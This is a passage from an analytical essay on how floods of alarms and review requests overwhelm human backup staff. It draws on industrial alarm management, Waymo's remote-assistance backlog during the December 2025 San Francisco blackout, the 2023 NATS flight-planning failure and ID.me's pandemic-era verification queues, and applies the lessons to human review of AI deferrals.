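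IChemE Safety Centre explains the average of one alarm every ten minutes by saying that an operator needs about ten minutes to work out what is wrong, correct it, and see the reading start to return to normal. At that rate, the ten alarms allowed after an upset would take 100 minutes. The higher limit makes sense only if many of the ten come from the same problem, need no more than a glance, or can wait. The simulator experiments support the higher limit in that sense, since they measured quick responses to alarms rather than complete repairs.

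Most plants far exceed these limits. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares the EEMUA recommendations with figures on actual plants from the company Matrikon.

| | EEMUA 191 | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | 1 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Peak alarms in ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 | 180 |
| Alarms that stay on (average) | 9 | 50 | 100 | 65 | 35 |
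| Share ranked high priority | 5% | 35% | 35% | 35% | 35% |

Matrikon sold alarm-management software, so it had an interest in showing a problem. The identical priority shares across four industries also suggest rounding or a pooled estimate. But other evidence also suggests a problem. Campbell Brown's *Synopsis* (1997), a BP engineer's notes on a meeting about alarm floods, includes interim results from the HSE survey. Some sites averaged more than one alarm every two minutes, and operators sometimes accepted alarms "blindly". Bransby estimated that poor alarm systems might cost as much as £1 million per site per year in avoidable incidents. At the same meeting, Jenkinson reported that nuclear plants in their early years received about 500 alarms a day against a target of 24, and 600 a minute in a flood against a target of six.

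In both comparisons, the plants exceed the limit for peaks by much more than the limit for averages. Alarms at the nuclear plants were about 20 times the target on an average day and 100 times the target in a flood. A control room's average can therefore look tolerable, or at least improvable, even when its operators have no chance of coping with an upset.

An operator accepts an alarm blindly by pressing the button to silence it without reading the alarm. This resembles rubber-stamping because the log contains a human response, and it resembles an ignored deferral because nobody has approved anything and the fault continues as if nobody had answered. ProSys, a software vendor, describes a further stage in Digital Refining's *Alarm floods and plant incidents*, in which alarms arrive so fast that the operator does nothing but silence them.

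Some operators give up on the alarm list altogether. The Energy Institute expects them to do this, and to look for another way to find the fault, at as few as ten alarms a minute. This may be their best option, but it means the alarm system no longer helps them in the situation it was built for.

The same figures show the limits of accident investigations as evidence. If peaks of 180 alarms or more are common, most floods must end without an explosion. At the Longford gas plant in Australia, where an explosion killed two people in 1998, operators had received 8,500 alarms in one 12-hour shift during an earlier incident, and 300 to 400 on an ordinary day. Investigators examine plants where something went badly wrong, so they can trace how a flood hid a particular alarm, but they cannot tell how often floods do harm or how often operators notice the right alarm during a flood and prevent an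 accident. ProSys's slogan, "Floods = incidents = loss", is much stronger than the evidence supports.

### One fault, hundreds of alarms

Engineers usually set alarm limits for a plant that is running normally. When a pump stops, the downstream flow drops, then the pressure, then the level in the next vessel, and each reading crosses a limit that was meaningful only while the pump ran. The first alarm or two identify the fault, and the rest are its consequences. If something else then breaks, its alarms join the same list, with nothing to distinguish them from the first fault's alarms.

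Computers made the problem worse by making alarms free to add. Each alarm on an old pneumatic panel cost money, so engineers had a reason to ask whether anyone needed it. Offshore Engineer's *Cause for alarm* mentions an offshore platform with more than 10,000 individual alarms.

The first remedy is to remove alarms that nobody needs. A team that includes operators asks what the operator should do when each alarm sounds. If there is no answer, that alarm should be removed. Often a few alarms, called "bad actors", produce most of the activity. At one petrochemical plant in the Energy Institute's note, nine alarms accounted for 85% of all activity, and one of them went off 921 times in a week. The company removed a quarter of its alarms and changed another 15%. The number of alarms that stayed on permanently fell from 30 to eight, but the average alarm rate fell by only 26%, which is surprisingly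 little given how much of the activity came from nine alarms.

Many repeated alarms come from a reading that hovers around its limit. Engineers can reduce them by adding a short delay before the alarm sounds, or a deadband, which is a gap between the value that triggers the alarm and the value that clears it. If an alarm sounds at 100 degrees and clears only at 95, a temperature that wobbles between 99 and 101 triggers it once instead of dozens of times.

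These measures mostly help on ordinary days. Reising and Montgomery (2005), in *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, compared 37 operator consoles with the EEMUA guide. In a passage that exida quotes, they concluded that floods would need more sophisticated methods, such as alarms that change with the state of the plant.

Ranking the remaining alarms helps the operator see which to handle first, though it doesn't reduce their number. The usual recommendation is to rank about 80% as low priority, 15% as medium and 5% as high. If the petrochemical plants' peak of 180 alarms has the same mix as the rest of their alarms, 63 of them are high priority. With the recommended mix there would be nine, which an operator might manage in ten minutes. A plant with too many high-priority alarms can't easily fix this one alarm at a time, and the IChemE Safety Centre advises reviewing the whole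 list instead.

Grouping combines alarms that have the same cause. Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has four parallel sets of reactor protection equipment, so that if one fails the others still work. A single problem could set off nearly the same alarm four times. The engineers could cut 696 alarms to 233 by giving each cause a single alarm. The operators didn't much like grouping, and Jenkinson's survey of nuclear plants also lists excessive grouping as a problem. One likely reason is that a group alarm may already be on when a second fault occurs in the group, so operators can easily miss the new fault.

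With suppression by plant state, the control system switches alarms on and off according to what the plant is doing. When a pump stops, the system keeps the alarm for the stopped pump and suppresses the alarms for the low flow, low pressure and low level that follow from it. The system restores those alarms when the pump starts again. Someone has to write down each state in advance, along with the readings that normally go with it.

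Results for this method vary widely, even with the same software. When BP tried ProSys's product on a unit of its Grangemouth refinery in 1996, data from two real shutdowns showed reductions of 18% and 23.5%. ProSys itself reported a 92% reduction for a heater shutdown, from 176 alarms in 45 minutes to 14. That is a drop from about 39 alarms every ten minutes to three, which would make a flood manageable. But a heater is a single piece of equipment whose shutdown always looks much the same, and ProSys presumably chose a favourable example. The Grangemouth figures are a better guide to what a first attempt achieves on a whole unit. Even the larger of those reductions, 23.5%, would only lower a peak of 180 alarms to 138.

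Shelving takes an alarm off the list for a limited time. At Drax, a British coal-fired power station, the system shelved any alarm that went off ten times in five minutes. The alarm stayed off the active list for 20 minutes and then returned on trial for another 20. If it started repeating during the trial, the system shelved it for 40 minutes, then 80, and so on up to 640. A change of colour on the alarm list showed the operator which alarms were shelved. The engineers had chosen these numbers from experience rather than theory.

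Sizewell B used grouping, state logic and shelving together. Its operators received an average of 730 "alert" alarms a day in 1997, and the station estimated that without these measures the figure would have been about 6,500. But the system also produced 5,970 lower-grade "information" alarms a day, so these measures had moved most of the messages to another list rather than removing them.

These remedies are still current. *Lessons in alarm management for well operations* (2024), from the oil and gas producers' association IOGP, covers filtering alarms, removing duplicates, suppressing alarms by event and by state, and ranking them better.

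### Shutdown without waiting for the operator

All of these remedies assume that a person will read the alarm and respond correctly. HSE's report on Milford Haven recommended that the final protection of a plant not depend on a person doing so. For the most dangerous faults, a separate sensor should automatically close a valve or stop a pump. For example, if the liquid in a tank rises past a set point, the sensor stops the inflow even if no one has read the alarm.

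An automatic shutdown loses production, and shutting a plant down and starting it up again are both dangerous. ProSys repeats a common estimate, without giving its source, that 70% of plant incidents happen during shutdown or startup. Engineers therefore reserve automatic shutdown for serious faults and leave the rest to people.

Automatic safety equipment can also fail. At the Buncefield oil depot in England in 2005, a tank's level gauge stopped working, so its high-level alarm never sounded. An independent switch should have raised a second alarm and cut off the flow, but it didn't work either. The tank overflowed, and the resulting fire caused about £1 billion of losses. Operators who misunderstand the situation may also override equipment that is working correctly, as happened at Three Mile Island.

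### Suppressing the alarm that matters

At Buncefield, too few alarms sounded rather than too many. The same was true at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, where a distillation tower overfilled during start-up, its backup high-level alarm failed to sound, and the explosions killed 15 people. In both cases the instruments had failed and nobody had suppressed the alarms, but an operator cannot tell whether an alarm is silent because nothing is wrong, because it is broken, or because somebody has switched it off.

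exida lists two ways in which alarm management can itself create this danger: a review may remove an alarm that the plant needed, or an alarm may be suppressed when it should sound. State-based suppression is particularly vulnerable to false readings, because it has to work out the state of the plant from the plant's instruments. Suppose the logic at Milford Haven had included a rule to suppress certain level alarms while the outlet valve was open. The control system had the valve down as open, so the rule would have silenced the alarms that showed it was shut.

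One fault can similarly mask another. A stopped pump and a leaking pipe both cause low flow, so a rule that suppresses low-flow alarms after the pump stops would also suppress those caused by a leak.

Shelving has a similar problem. An alarm that keeps repeating may have a faulty sensor, or the plant may be drifting in and out of a dangerous condition. The Drax rule could keep such an alarm off the active list for up to 640 minutes, which is longer than a normal shift. National Power, which ran the station, recorded every occurrence in a journal that operators could read, but an operator is unlikely to check it during an alarm flood.

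The figures for these remedies count alarms, so they don't establish whether the remedies make a plant safer. By that measure, disconnecting the whole alarm system would score best. A better test would measure whether operators found the real fault sooner and how often the rules hid something they needed. The experiments with grouped and revised alarm displays measured response times and accuracy, but in a simulator and without rules that suppressed alarms. Still, operators at Milford Haven probably wouldn't have been worse off with a tenth of the alarms, and the case for removing the obviously useless ones doesn't depend on precise measurement.

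### How far alarms resemble deferrals

An alarm tells an operator about a process that continues even if nobody responds, such as a rising liquid level, so an operator who falls behind loses control of the plant. A deferral may hold the decision until somebody answers. An unanswered payment, for example, is not sent, and the main effect of an analyst falling behind is that people wait. This difference disappears if the overflow rule allows the case after a time limit, as the Brazilian rule does, because an unanswered deferral can then lead to damage after a short delay, much as an unanswered alarm can.

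The bank's backlog also outlasts the earthquake, because the bank has to decide each waiting payment, whereas an operator who regains control of a plant doesn't have to go back and answer the alarms from two hours ago. Most of those alarms have cleared or no longer matter.

The most important difference, however, is how many items in the flood need separate work. Hundreds of alarms may come from one stuck valve, and opening it deals with nearly all of them. The thousand payments that the bank defers in an hour after the earthquake also have a common cause, but reviewers can't remove it, and each payment has its own right answer. Alarms that repeat the same information can be removed without harm, but removing a deferred payment from the queue means deciding it without a review. A result like the 92% reduction for the ProSys heater is therefore not a sensible target for deferrals.

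Some deferrals do raise the same question, though. Suppose 300 of the thousand payments go to one new relief fund. At six cases an hour, reviewing them one by one would take 50 hours of analysts' time. A single analyst could investigate the fund for two hours and settle all 300 at once. If ten coding agents need to know which time zone defines a business day, one answer would do for all of them. Grouping deferrals carries the same danger as grouping alarms. A wrong answer about the fund would apply to all 300 payments, and a payment from one hijacked customer account among them would pass unseen.

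Grouping and suppressing alarms depends on knowing how one fault causes another. A plant's engineers have drawings of every pipe, so they know that a stopped pump will cause low flow in the pipe it feeds. No such drawing links a bank's fraud model, a hospital's triage system and a software company's coding agents. Even within one organisation, teams may have bought their systems from different suppliers, and nobody may know which systems will become uncertain at the same time. Separate organisations also lack a common operator with the authority to shut everything down, as a plant's control room can.

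A bank could still write rules for its own systems in advance. For example, after a declared earthquake, a first payment to a hotel in the affected region could stop being a reason to defer, just as a plant can suppress a low-flow alarm once the pump has stopped. But a criminal can learn the rule and pose as a hotel, whereas pipes don't adapt to exploit a suppressed alarm. Even the plant's engineers could write rules only for states they had foreseen, and a crisis may produce others.

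The practice of setting a limit per person and measuring how long the load exceeds it carries over to AI review, but the limit of ten alarms in ten minutes does not, because it assumes quick responses and many alarms with a shared cause. A review team would learn more from tracking its hours above capacity than from its monthly average, because the benchmark table and the nuclear survey both showed much larger gaps at the peaks.

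The IChemE Safety Centre also suggests testing a proposed change by applying it to the alarms of the past month or year. A bank can do this with its deferrals more easily than a refinery can with its alarms, because it has each payment on file and often learns later which ones were fraudulent. The bank could count both the fraudulent payments a new rule would have released and the review work it would have saved. The alarm studies did not measure both. The test would be most useful if the records included at least one past emergency.

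The requirement that every alarm have a defined response is also worth keeping. It would let the bank check whether an analyst could do anything useful with a case before sending it to her. She couldn't if she had no way to reach the customer and no information beyond what the model already used.

The former HSE inspector behind Human Factors 101 worked as a regulator on the principle that a company can claim only limited risk reduction for its alarms, because a person has to notice the alarm, understand it and act in time. The same limit applies to a company that describes human review as a safeguard for its AI systems. In the queueing example, the 36 reviewers could examine only 15% of the cases deferred during the shock.

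## The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the affected area. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, had hundreds of driverless taxis operating there. The outage affected many of the cars at once, and by early evening they were sending more requests for human confirmation than Waymo's staff could answer promptly. Some cars waited at intersections for a reply.

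### What the cars were asking

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. When the software is unsure, the car also asks a remote assistant, a person in an operations centre, to confirm that it is safe and appropriate to cross. The car waits until an assistant has handled the request, because a wrong guess could send it into cross traffic. Waymo (2026) described this check in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses its passenger service, and said that requests are usually handled promptly.

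Waymo introduced the check during its early deployment, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post it published three days after the blackout. The check had worked well in smaller outages.

Remote assistants answer a question or suggest a path, but the car's software does the steering and decides whether to follow the advice. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use such assistants. Waymo replied that an answer takes seconds on average, and that the software resolves the vast majority of requests by itself before an assistant responds. Most unanswered requests therefore cause no problem. But when assistants were overloaded, a car that had asked for confirmation at a dark signal had to wait, and a car waiting at an intersection obstructs traffic. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that a truck that gets no answer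 instead makes a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith argues that what a car does while it waits for help should affect its level on the industry's scale of driving automation. A system that keeps moving safely or reaches a safe stop belongs at level 4. If it simply pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not, he thinks level 3 is arguably the right label.

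### From noon to the evening

Waymo detected the first dark traffic signals at about noon and says its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 3 PM it began calling cars back to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. An hour later it told the San Francisco Chronicle that the service was still running, according to *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), a Chronicle story reprinted by Mass Transit.

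At about 5 PM the number of confirmation requests rose far above normal, and answers began to take longer. At 5:46 PM Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, that one of her cars was blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire. At about 5:55 PM Waymo suspended the service and worked faster to park the cars or bring them in. At 8:24 PM Mawakana wrote to Lurie that all the places he had reported were clear. The service resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

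City officials say the trouble with the cars began earlier. Mary Ellen Carroll, who directs the city's Department of Emergency Management, told a hearing in March 2026 that it began "almost immediately", The Voice of San Francisco reported. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says that Waymo cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that caused the outage. The blockage on the way to the substation presumably happened well before 5 PM. Both accounts could be true if a few cars stopped early for reasons unrelated to the queue of requests, but then the queue doesn't explain everything that went wrong that day.

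### How large the overload was

Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the blacked-out area. Over the whole day, the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals.

Waymo also counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the area, or about two per vehicle. SFCTA's summary misreported these as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the cars in the remaining cases, which fits SFCTA's figure of at least 63 retrievals. Some of those cars were parked out of the way of traffic.

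The stops lasted at least 53 hours in total. Waymo's count includes cars stuck in congestion or behind another stopped vehicle, not just those at dark signals, and excludes stops shorter than two minutes. The number of cars waiting for an assistant could therefore be much lower than 1,593, or higher if shorter waits are included.

The best-known staffing figure, from Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), is about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. That figure is for February 2026, and the number on duty the night of the blackout may have been different. The 70 also served Waymo's other cities. Not all of them could necessarily confirm a crossing, because the system sends each request only to an assistant with the right certification.

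Dark signals alone might not have overwhelmed such a team. If each of 7,000 crossings needed a confirmation that took 30 seconds, the work would total 58 hours, and 70 idle assistants could finish it in 50 minutes. Both the number of confirmations and the time for each are probably too high. But the assistants would also have had ordinary requests to handle. If those kept them busy 80% of the time, they could take on only 1,680 extra confirmations an hour. Seven thousand requests spread evenly over five hours would just fit within that limit. If half of them came in a single hour, more than 1,800 would still be waiting when it ended.

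So either the requests came in a sharp burst, or the assistants had less time to spare than this, or something else was filling the queue. Smith has seen poor systems for sorting and assigning requests across the industry, and he speculates that they could make delays grow far beyond what a staff shortage would cause. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Helping the car at the back of such a jam achieves nothing until somebody frees the one in front, and the congestion may trigger requests from other cars.

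The blackout was a mild test in one respect, because it increased demand for Waymo's assistants without reducing the number available. They work in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, so none of them lost power at home or had to cross a dark city to reach work. An earthquake in San Francisco would not affect them either, but it would affect the invented bank's analysts along with its customers.

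### The overload reached the telephone line

Police, firefighters and dispatchers can call a Waymo hotline to have a car moved when it is in the way. City staff called it 31 times that day, and Carroll told the hearing that one caller was on hold for 53 minutes. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of Fast Company's review of city records, puts the total time on the line at nearly three hours and says that 911 calls rose by 40%. If these second-hand figures are right, the city's dispatchers were losing hours to the hotline while they had more emergency calls to answer.

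Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed its responses on the hotline. This could happen if the same people answer both. In its letter to Markey, the company says its Event Response Team deals with the police, arranges towing and handles the most complex requests. *Advice, not control* counts this team among the 70. Neither source makes clear who answers the hotline.

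Both queues kept streets blocked. Cars blocked the street while they waited for an assistant, and people who needed to get through waited on the telephone to have the cars moved. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo vehicles directly hindered emergency services, and one of them delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

Emergency crews, who had never agreed to act as Waymo's backup, moved some of the cars. Waymo mentioned two cases in its filing, but Carroll told the hearing that crews had to move many of the cars and had become "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles". Unlike in the earlier examples, where an overloaded review team harmed the people whose cases were waiting, much of the burden here fell on people with no connection to the company.

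Lurie got through because he could text the co-chief executive. Texting worked for five messages in three hours, but it can't replace a hotline. Bilal Mahmood, one of the city supervisors who called the hearing, compared the wait of nearly an hour with the 30 seconds that state law requires.

### Who should have acted, and when

Waymo apologised to the city. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response programme, took "full responsibility for the communication gaps" and called the delay in contacting officials unacceptable. He said the company had not cancelled trips immediately because its protocol is to get passengers to their destinations. Waymo also said the power company's estimates for restoring electricity had been too optimistic. But about a month earlier, it had argued in its filing to the state that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission's rulemaking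 needed to address.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that the problem was an "operational management failure", not a software failure, because Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once. He said that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began to have trouble, and that an earthquake could leave thousands of them blocking the roads.

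Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, drew a different lesson in a Reuters analysis carried by Cyprus Mail. In her view, remote staff exist for when the system doesn't respond as it should, so the federal government should regulate them and make sure there are backup staff for a catastrophic failure. She and Koopman both wanted companies to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size.

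William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo. He thought the jams could have cleared if the cars had been allowed to cross without the extra check.

Of the three proposals, Koopman's would reduce the number of requests by taking cars off the road, Cummings's would add people to answer them, and Riggs's would stop the cars from sending them. Koopman's was the easiest to carry out that evening, since Waymo needed no new staff or software to stop accepting trips. Waymo suspended service nearly an hour after the surge and almost three hours after its own facilities lost power. But the suspension left people with fewer ways to get home when some trains had also stopped. The requests also would not have ended at once, because cars returning to a depot still have to cross dark intersections.

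A company can make this decision depend on how busy its staff are. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors its remote staff's workload in real time and will offer fewer robotaxis, call in more people or move work to another centre if necessary. Zoox cited no emergency in which this had worked.

CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reported a different cause for the stoppages, which was that cellular service failed and the cars lost contact with their base. Waymo's filing describes slow answers rather than lost connections, and the company told the hearing that the system was overwhelmed. If many cars lost contact, Cummings's extra staff could not have reached them. The overload explanation is better supported, since Waymo acknowledged the overload from the first week even though it reflected badly on the company. Some cars may have had both problems.

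### A message that lets the cars go

Waymo's filing describes two changes. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dead signals spike, so staff can act sooner. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which notifies the cars there and reduces the number of requests they send. Frances Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, as saying that in such an outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance".

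This works like suppressing alarms by plant state. Once someone has confirmed the outage, hundreds of cars no longer have to report it individually. It should prevent the same queue from forming again, and it costs far less than keeping hundreds of assistants on standby for a rare event.

But a confirmation seems to have covered both whether the signal was really dead and whether it was safe to cross that intersection at that moment. The message settles only the first question, which can be answered once for the whole region. The second depends on the pedestrians, the cross traffic and any police officer directing vehicles. The car now decides by itself whether it is safe to cross, at intersections that are more disorderly than usual.

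How much safety this gives up depends on how often assistants used to tell a car not to go. If they approved almost every crossing, the check did little but cause delay. If they stopped one in fifty, the cars would have lost about 140 useful refusals over 7,000 crossings. Waymo has not published the rate. Its 7,000 successful crossings don't show how much safety was given up, because they presumably include cars that crossed with a human's approval.

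Human reviewers also make mistakes. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office on his inquiry, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

A later recall suggests that the second question can be hard for the cars. Mack Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo recalled its robotaxis in November 2026 for a software update because of problems with closed freeway lanes and manually controlled intersections. Police had directed traffic by hand at some intersections during the blackout. The recall concerns the kind of place where a car would now proceed without asking, though it doesn't show that the repair caused any harm.

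A shared message can also give every car in an area the same false information, if somebody marks the wrong area or leaves the mark in place after the power returns. And the message covers only dead traffic lights. After an earthquake, the cars might send questions about rubble, fallen wires or a cracked bridge, and nobody could answer them all at once.

Waymo could make this repair because one company owned the software, employed the assistants and could see all the requests. The 829 vehicles ran the same system and met the same unfamiliar condition, so it is not surprising that they all requested help. The blackout is good evidence that a shared shock can overload a common pool of reviewers, but much weaker evidence about what happens when AI systems at banks, hospitals and software companies all request human review at once, because nobody there could suspend every service or send every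 system the same message.

### What Waymo has not disclosed

Nobody outside Waymo knows how many requests its cars sent that evening, how many assistants were working or how long the cars waited for an answer. When the state commission asked how long the stoppages lasted, Waymo gave the number of stoppages but not their durations. At the March hearing, Waymo also declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity.

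On 9 January a Waymo representative refused to give the commission the number of stops, citing trade secrets, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reported. Waymo disclosed the number three weeks later.

All seven companies in Markey's inquiry refused to reveal how often their vehicles get human help. Waymo argued that the figure would show competitors its engineering progress. It also said the raw number of requests was immaterial because the software resolves most of them before anyone answers. That is a fair point about how well the cars drive on an ordinary day, but to judge whether the staff could cope with an emergency, an outsider would need to know how many requests have to wait for a person and how quickly that number can rise.

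The same letter says that Waymo plans its staffing from records of requests by city and time of day, and from forecasts of trips and mileage. This is sensible for normal demand, but it carries the risk described for the 36 reviewers, whose ordinary records made a surge of requests look impossible. Waymo's four operations centres can take over each other's work if one is lost, but this doesn't protect the company against a surge that fills all four.

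The public record also does not show whether the assistants' answers got worse. Most of the stopped cars eventually drove on, but that would have happened whether assistants checked every crossing carefully or approved crossings without looking to clear the queue. Waymo could find out by comparing that hour with the same hour on an ordinary Saturday, since it logs every interaction and measures its assistants on correctness and handling time.

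### Regulators and later incidents

California's utilities commission and Department of Motor Vehicles said soon after the blackout that they were looking into it. In August 2026, the commission's staff approved Waymo's expansion into more of the state (California Public Utilities Commission, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). Before approving it, they asked Waymo for its procedures to protect riders during operational disruptions, and the company described its response teams and how it would communicate with passengers.

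San Diego's transit agency had objected to the expansion, citing the blackout as an example of what might happen to its buses and trolleys. The staff ruled that this was outside the scope of their review, which covered only whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met existing requirements. The Department of Motor Vehicles is responsible for deciding whether the cars can operate safely on public roads, so the approval is not a judgement on how Waymo handled the blackout.

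Waymo's cars have blocked San Francisco's streets again since the blackout. Darius Popa's *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (2026) reports that some ran out of charge and held up traffic on 4 July 2026. Lurie then asked the state for standards on how robotaxis operate during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). On 18 November, floods stopped several cars, and Waymo paused its service at about 11 a.m., according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco* (2026).

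An empty battery or a flooded street can stop a car even when human help isn't delayed, so neither incident is evidence of a second backlog. The incidents also don't show whether the repair works, because it applies to dark traffic signals and won't be tested until the next large blackout.

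## Three other emergencies in which automation outran its human backup

There are more figures for three earlier emergencies than for the San Francisco blackout. In each, either software handed people more work than they could do, or the people who normally checked it became unavailable. The figures come from an official review, a congressional investigation and the companies' own reports.

### A flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris

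Before an airliner crosses controlled airspace, the airline files a flight plan listing the route, speed and aircraft type. In the UK, a computer system works out which part of each route lies in British airspace and passes it to the air traffic controllers. NATS, the company that runs the country's main air traffic service, owns the system, which processes 700 to 800 plans an hour on a busy day. The system failed on 28 August 2023, a public holiday. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) reports what an independent panel found about the failure.

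At 8:32 that morning, the system received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. It searched for the point where the aircraft would leave UK airspace and chose the code DVL, for Deauville in France. But in the airline's original plan, DVL meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, so the aircraft appeared to leave the UK before it had entered. The software treated this as corrupt data and disconnected itself, as designed, so that false data could not reach the controllers. The backup system then ran the same software on the same plan and disconnected itself too. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

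From then on, staff had to type in flight data by hand. NATS kept seven terminals at its Swanwick centre for correcting the few plans that the software rejected on a normal day, and the people there could enter about 60 plans an hour. Demand was 800 an hour, so utilisation was about 13, slightly worse than at the invented bank after the earthquake. The Prestwick centre also had terminals, but nobody there had learned to enter a full plan.

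The controllers had some time, because the system always stores processed data for the next four hours of traffic. But aircraft change speed, height and route, and staff had to type in each change. NATS told the panel that after about two hours there are too many changes for manual entry to keep up. Staff therefore concentrated on aircraft already in the air. Disruption adds to this work, because airlines amend their plans as they look for other routes and departure times.

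The overflow rule was to wait on the ground. NATS asked Eurocontrol, which manages traffic flow across Europe, to limit departures to the UK and within it. The limit was 360 flights an hour from 11:00, then fell to 60 from about 12:30 and 30 from 13:00. NATS set these limits to match what its staff could keep up to date. Because it had the power to hold aircraft on the ground, the queue formed at the airports instead of in the control room.

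The panel found no safety incidents that resulted directly from the failure, so the rule worked as intended. But the failure affected more than 700,000 people, about 300,000 of whom had their flights cancelled. The panel puts the total cost at £75 million to £100 million, including about £65 million for the airlines. NATS expected a penalty of about £1.8 million. Passengers had no right to fixed compensation because the regulator considered the failure an extraordinary circumstance, and some waited months for the airlines to repay their hotel and food bills.

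NATS restored automatic processing at 14:27, just under six hours after the failure, and Eurocontrol lifted the last restrictions at 18:03. But aircraft and crews were in the wrong places and later flights were already full, so some passengers didn't complete their journeys until the following weekend.

Staff spent part of those six hours asking for help one level at a time. The engineer who could fully restart the system was on call at home and took an hour and a half to arrive. Following the escalation procedure, staff contacted the design expert after more than three hours and the manufacturer after more than four. The manufacturer estimates that it found the solution within 30 minutes. Having each level try everything it can before contacting the next makes sense for an ordinary fault, but here it kept the people who could solve the problem from working on it for most of the morning.

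The system also handed over far more than it needed to, because it stopped processing every plan when only one was doubtful. NATS argued that the software could not tell whether one plan or many were faulty, so stopping was the safest choice. The panel disagreed and thought the software should have been designed to set the bad plan aside. The panel later learned that the 2018 version had a check that would have sent this plan to a person and let the system carry on with the rest. The supplier left the check out when it rewrote the software in 2021, and NATS had not known the check existed.

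NATS estimated that about 200 extra manual staff, on duty around the clock for the busiest seven months of the year, could replace 80% of the system's capacity for £10.75 million a year. Even if they had prevented the entire loss, they would have paid for themselves only if such a failure happened every seven to nine years. NATS also expected that so much manual entry would cause more typing errors. The panel agreed that a full manual backup was not justified, but asked NATS to look for an intermediate option.

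The failure shows how little a backup team can do when its employer has staffed it for occasional corrections. A company in 2026 that had to switch off an AI system and fall back on the people who used to fix its mistakes would have the same problem. A second copy of the same model wouldn't help if an unusual input had stopped the first. The failure can't show how often an AI system will defer in a crisis, because it involved a fixed rule, not machine learning, and the rule rejected only one odd plan on a day when traffic was otherwise normal.

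### Ten hours for a video interview

More than 22 million Americans lost their jobs early in the pandemic. State governments had to pay unemployment benefits quickly while criminals applied in stolen names and many public offices were closed. At least 25 state agencies hired ID.me, a company that checks people's identities online.

ID.me (2022) described the process in a letter to two U.S. House committees. An applicant uploads a selfie and a photo of an identity document, and facial recognition software compares the two faces. The company also looks for the applicant in financial and telephone records. Verification takes minutes for 85–90% of applicants who use this process. The system passes the other 10–15% to an employee called a Trusted Referee, who examines their documents in a video call.

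Only a referee could refuse an applicant. This protected people from wrong refusals by the software, but it also meant that applicants in the video queue got no decision until a referee was free.

*Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Release Evidence Facial Recognition Company ID.me Downplayed Excessive Wait* (House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, 2022) reports that in April 2021, the average wait for a video call was four hours or more in 14 of the 21 states where ID.me checked benefit claims. It was nearly six hours in Washington state and nearly ten in North Dakota. The two committee chairs, both Democrats, were highly critical of the company, but the waiting times are ID.me's own data.

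The findings don't include the number of referees, so nobody can calculate their utilisation, but demand is easier to estimate. ID.me verified nearly 10 million benefit claimants in the two years to February 2022. If 10–15% of them needed a video call, there were 1 million to 1.5 million calls, or roughly 40,000 to 60,000 a month. If each call took 15 minutes, which is a guess, fewer than 100 full-time referees could have handled 60,000 a month. Calls may have been longer, and some months were surely much busier. Still, the extra staff would probably have cost little compared with the delay, especially as they would have had regular work, unlike the 200 people NATS considered.

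In New Jersey, the average wait that April was six minutes. The committees suggest that this was because the state had also hired another company to check people in person. But according to ID.me's letter, its own in-person service, which it ran with a partner firm and only New Jersey used, began in November 2021. If the committees meant this service, it can't explain a short wait seven months earlier. Applicants seem not to have all been in a single queue, since the wait was six minutes in one state and ten hours in another. Sharing the referees would at least have evened out the waits.

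ID.me had also stopped letting people book appointments, because it decided they were "hindering efficiency". Presumably some people missed their appointments and left referees idle. A constant queue keeps every referee busy, but each applicant has to sit by a screen for hours. The committees point out that about 15% of American adults had no smartphone in 2021 and 23% had no desktop or laptop computer. Someone on a shared library computer can't easily wait four hours, and people who gave up were in effect refused without a referee reviewing their case.

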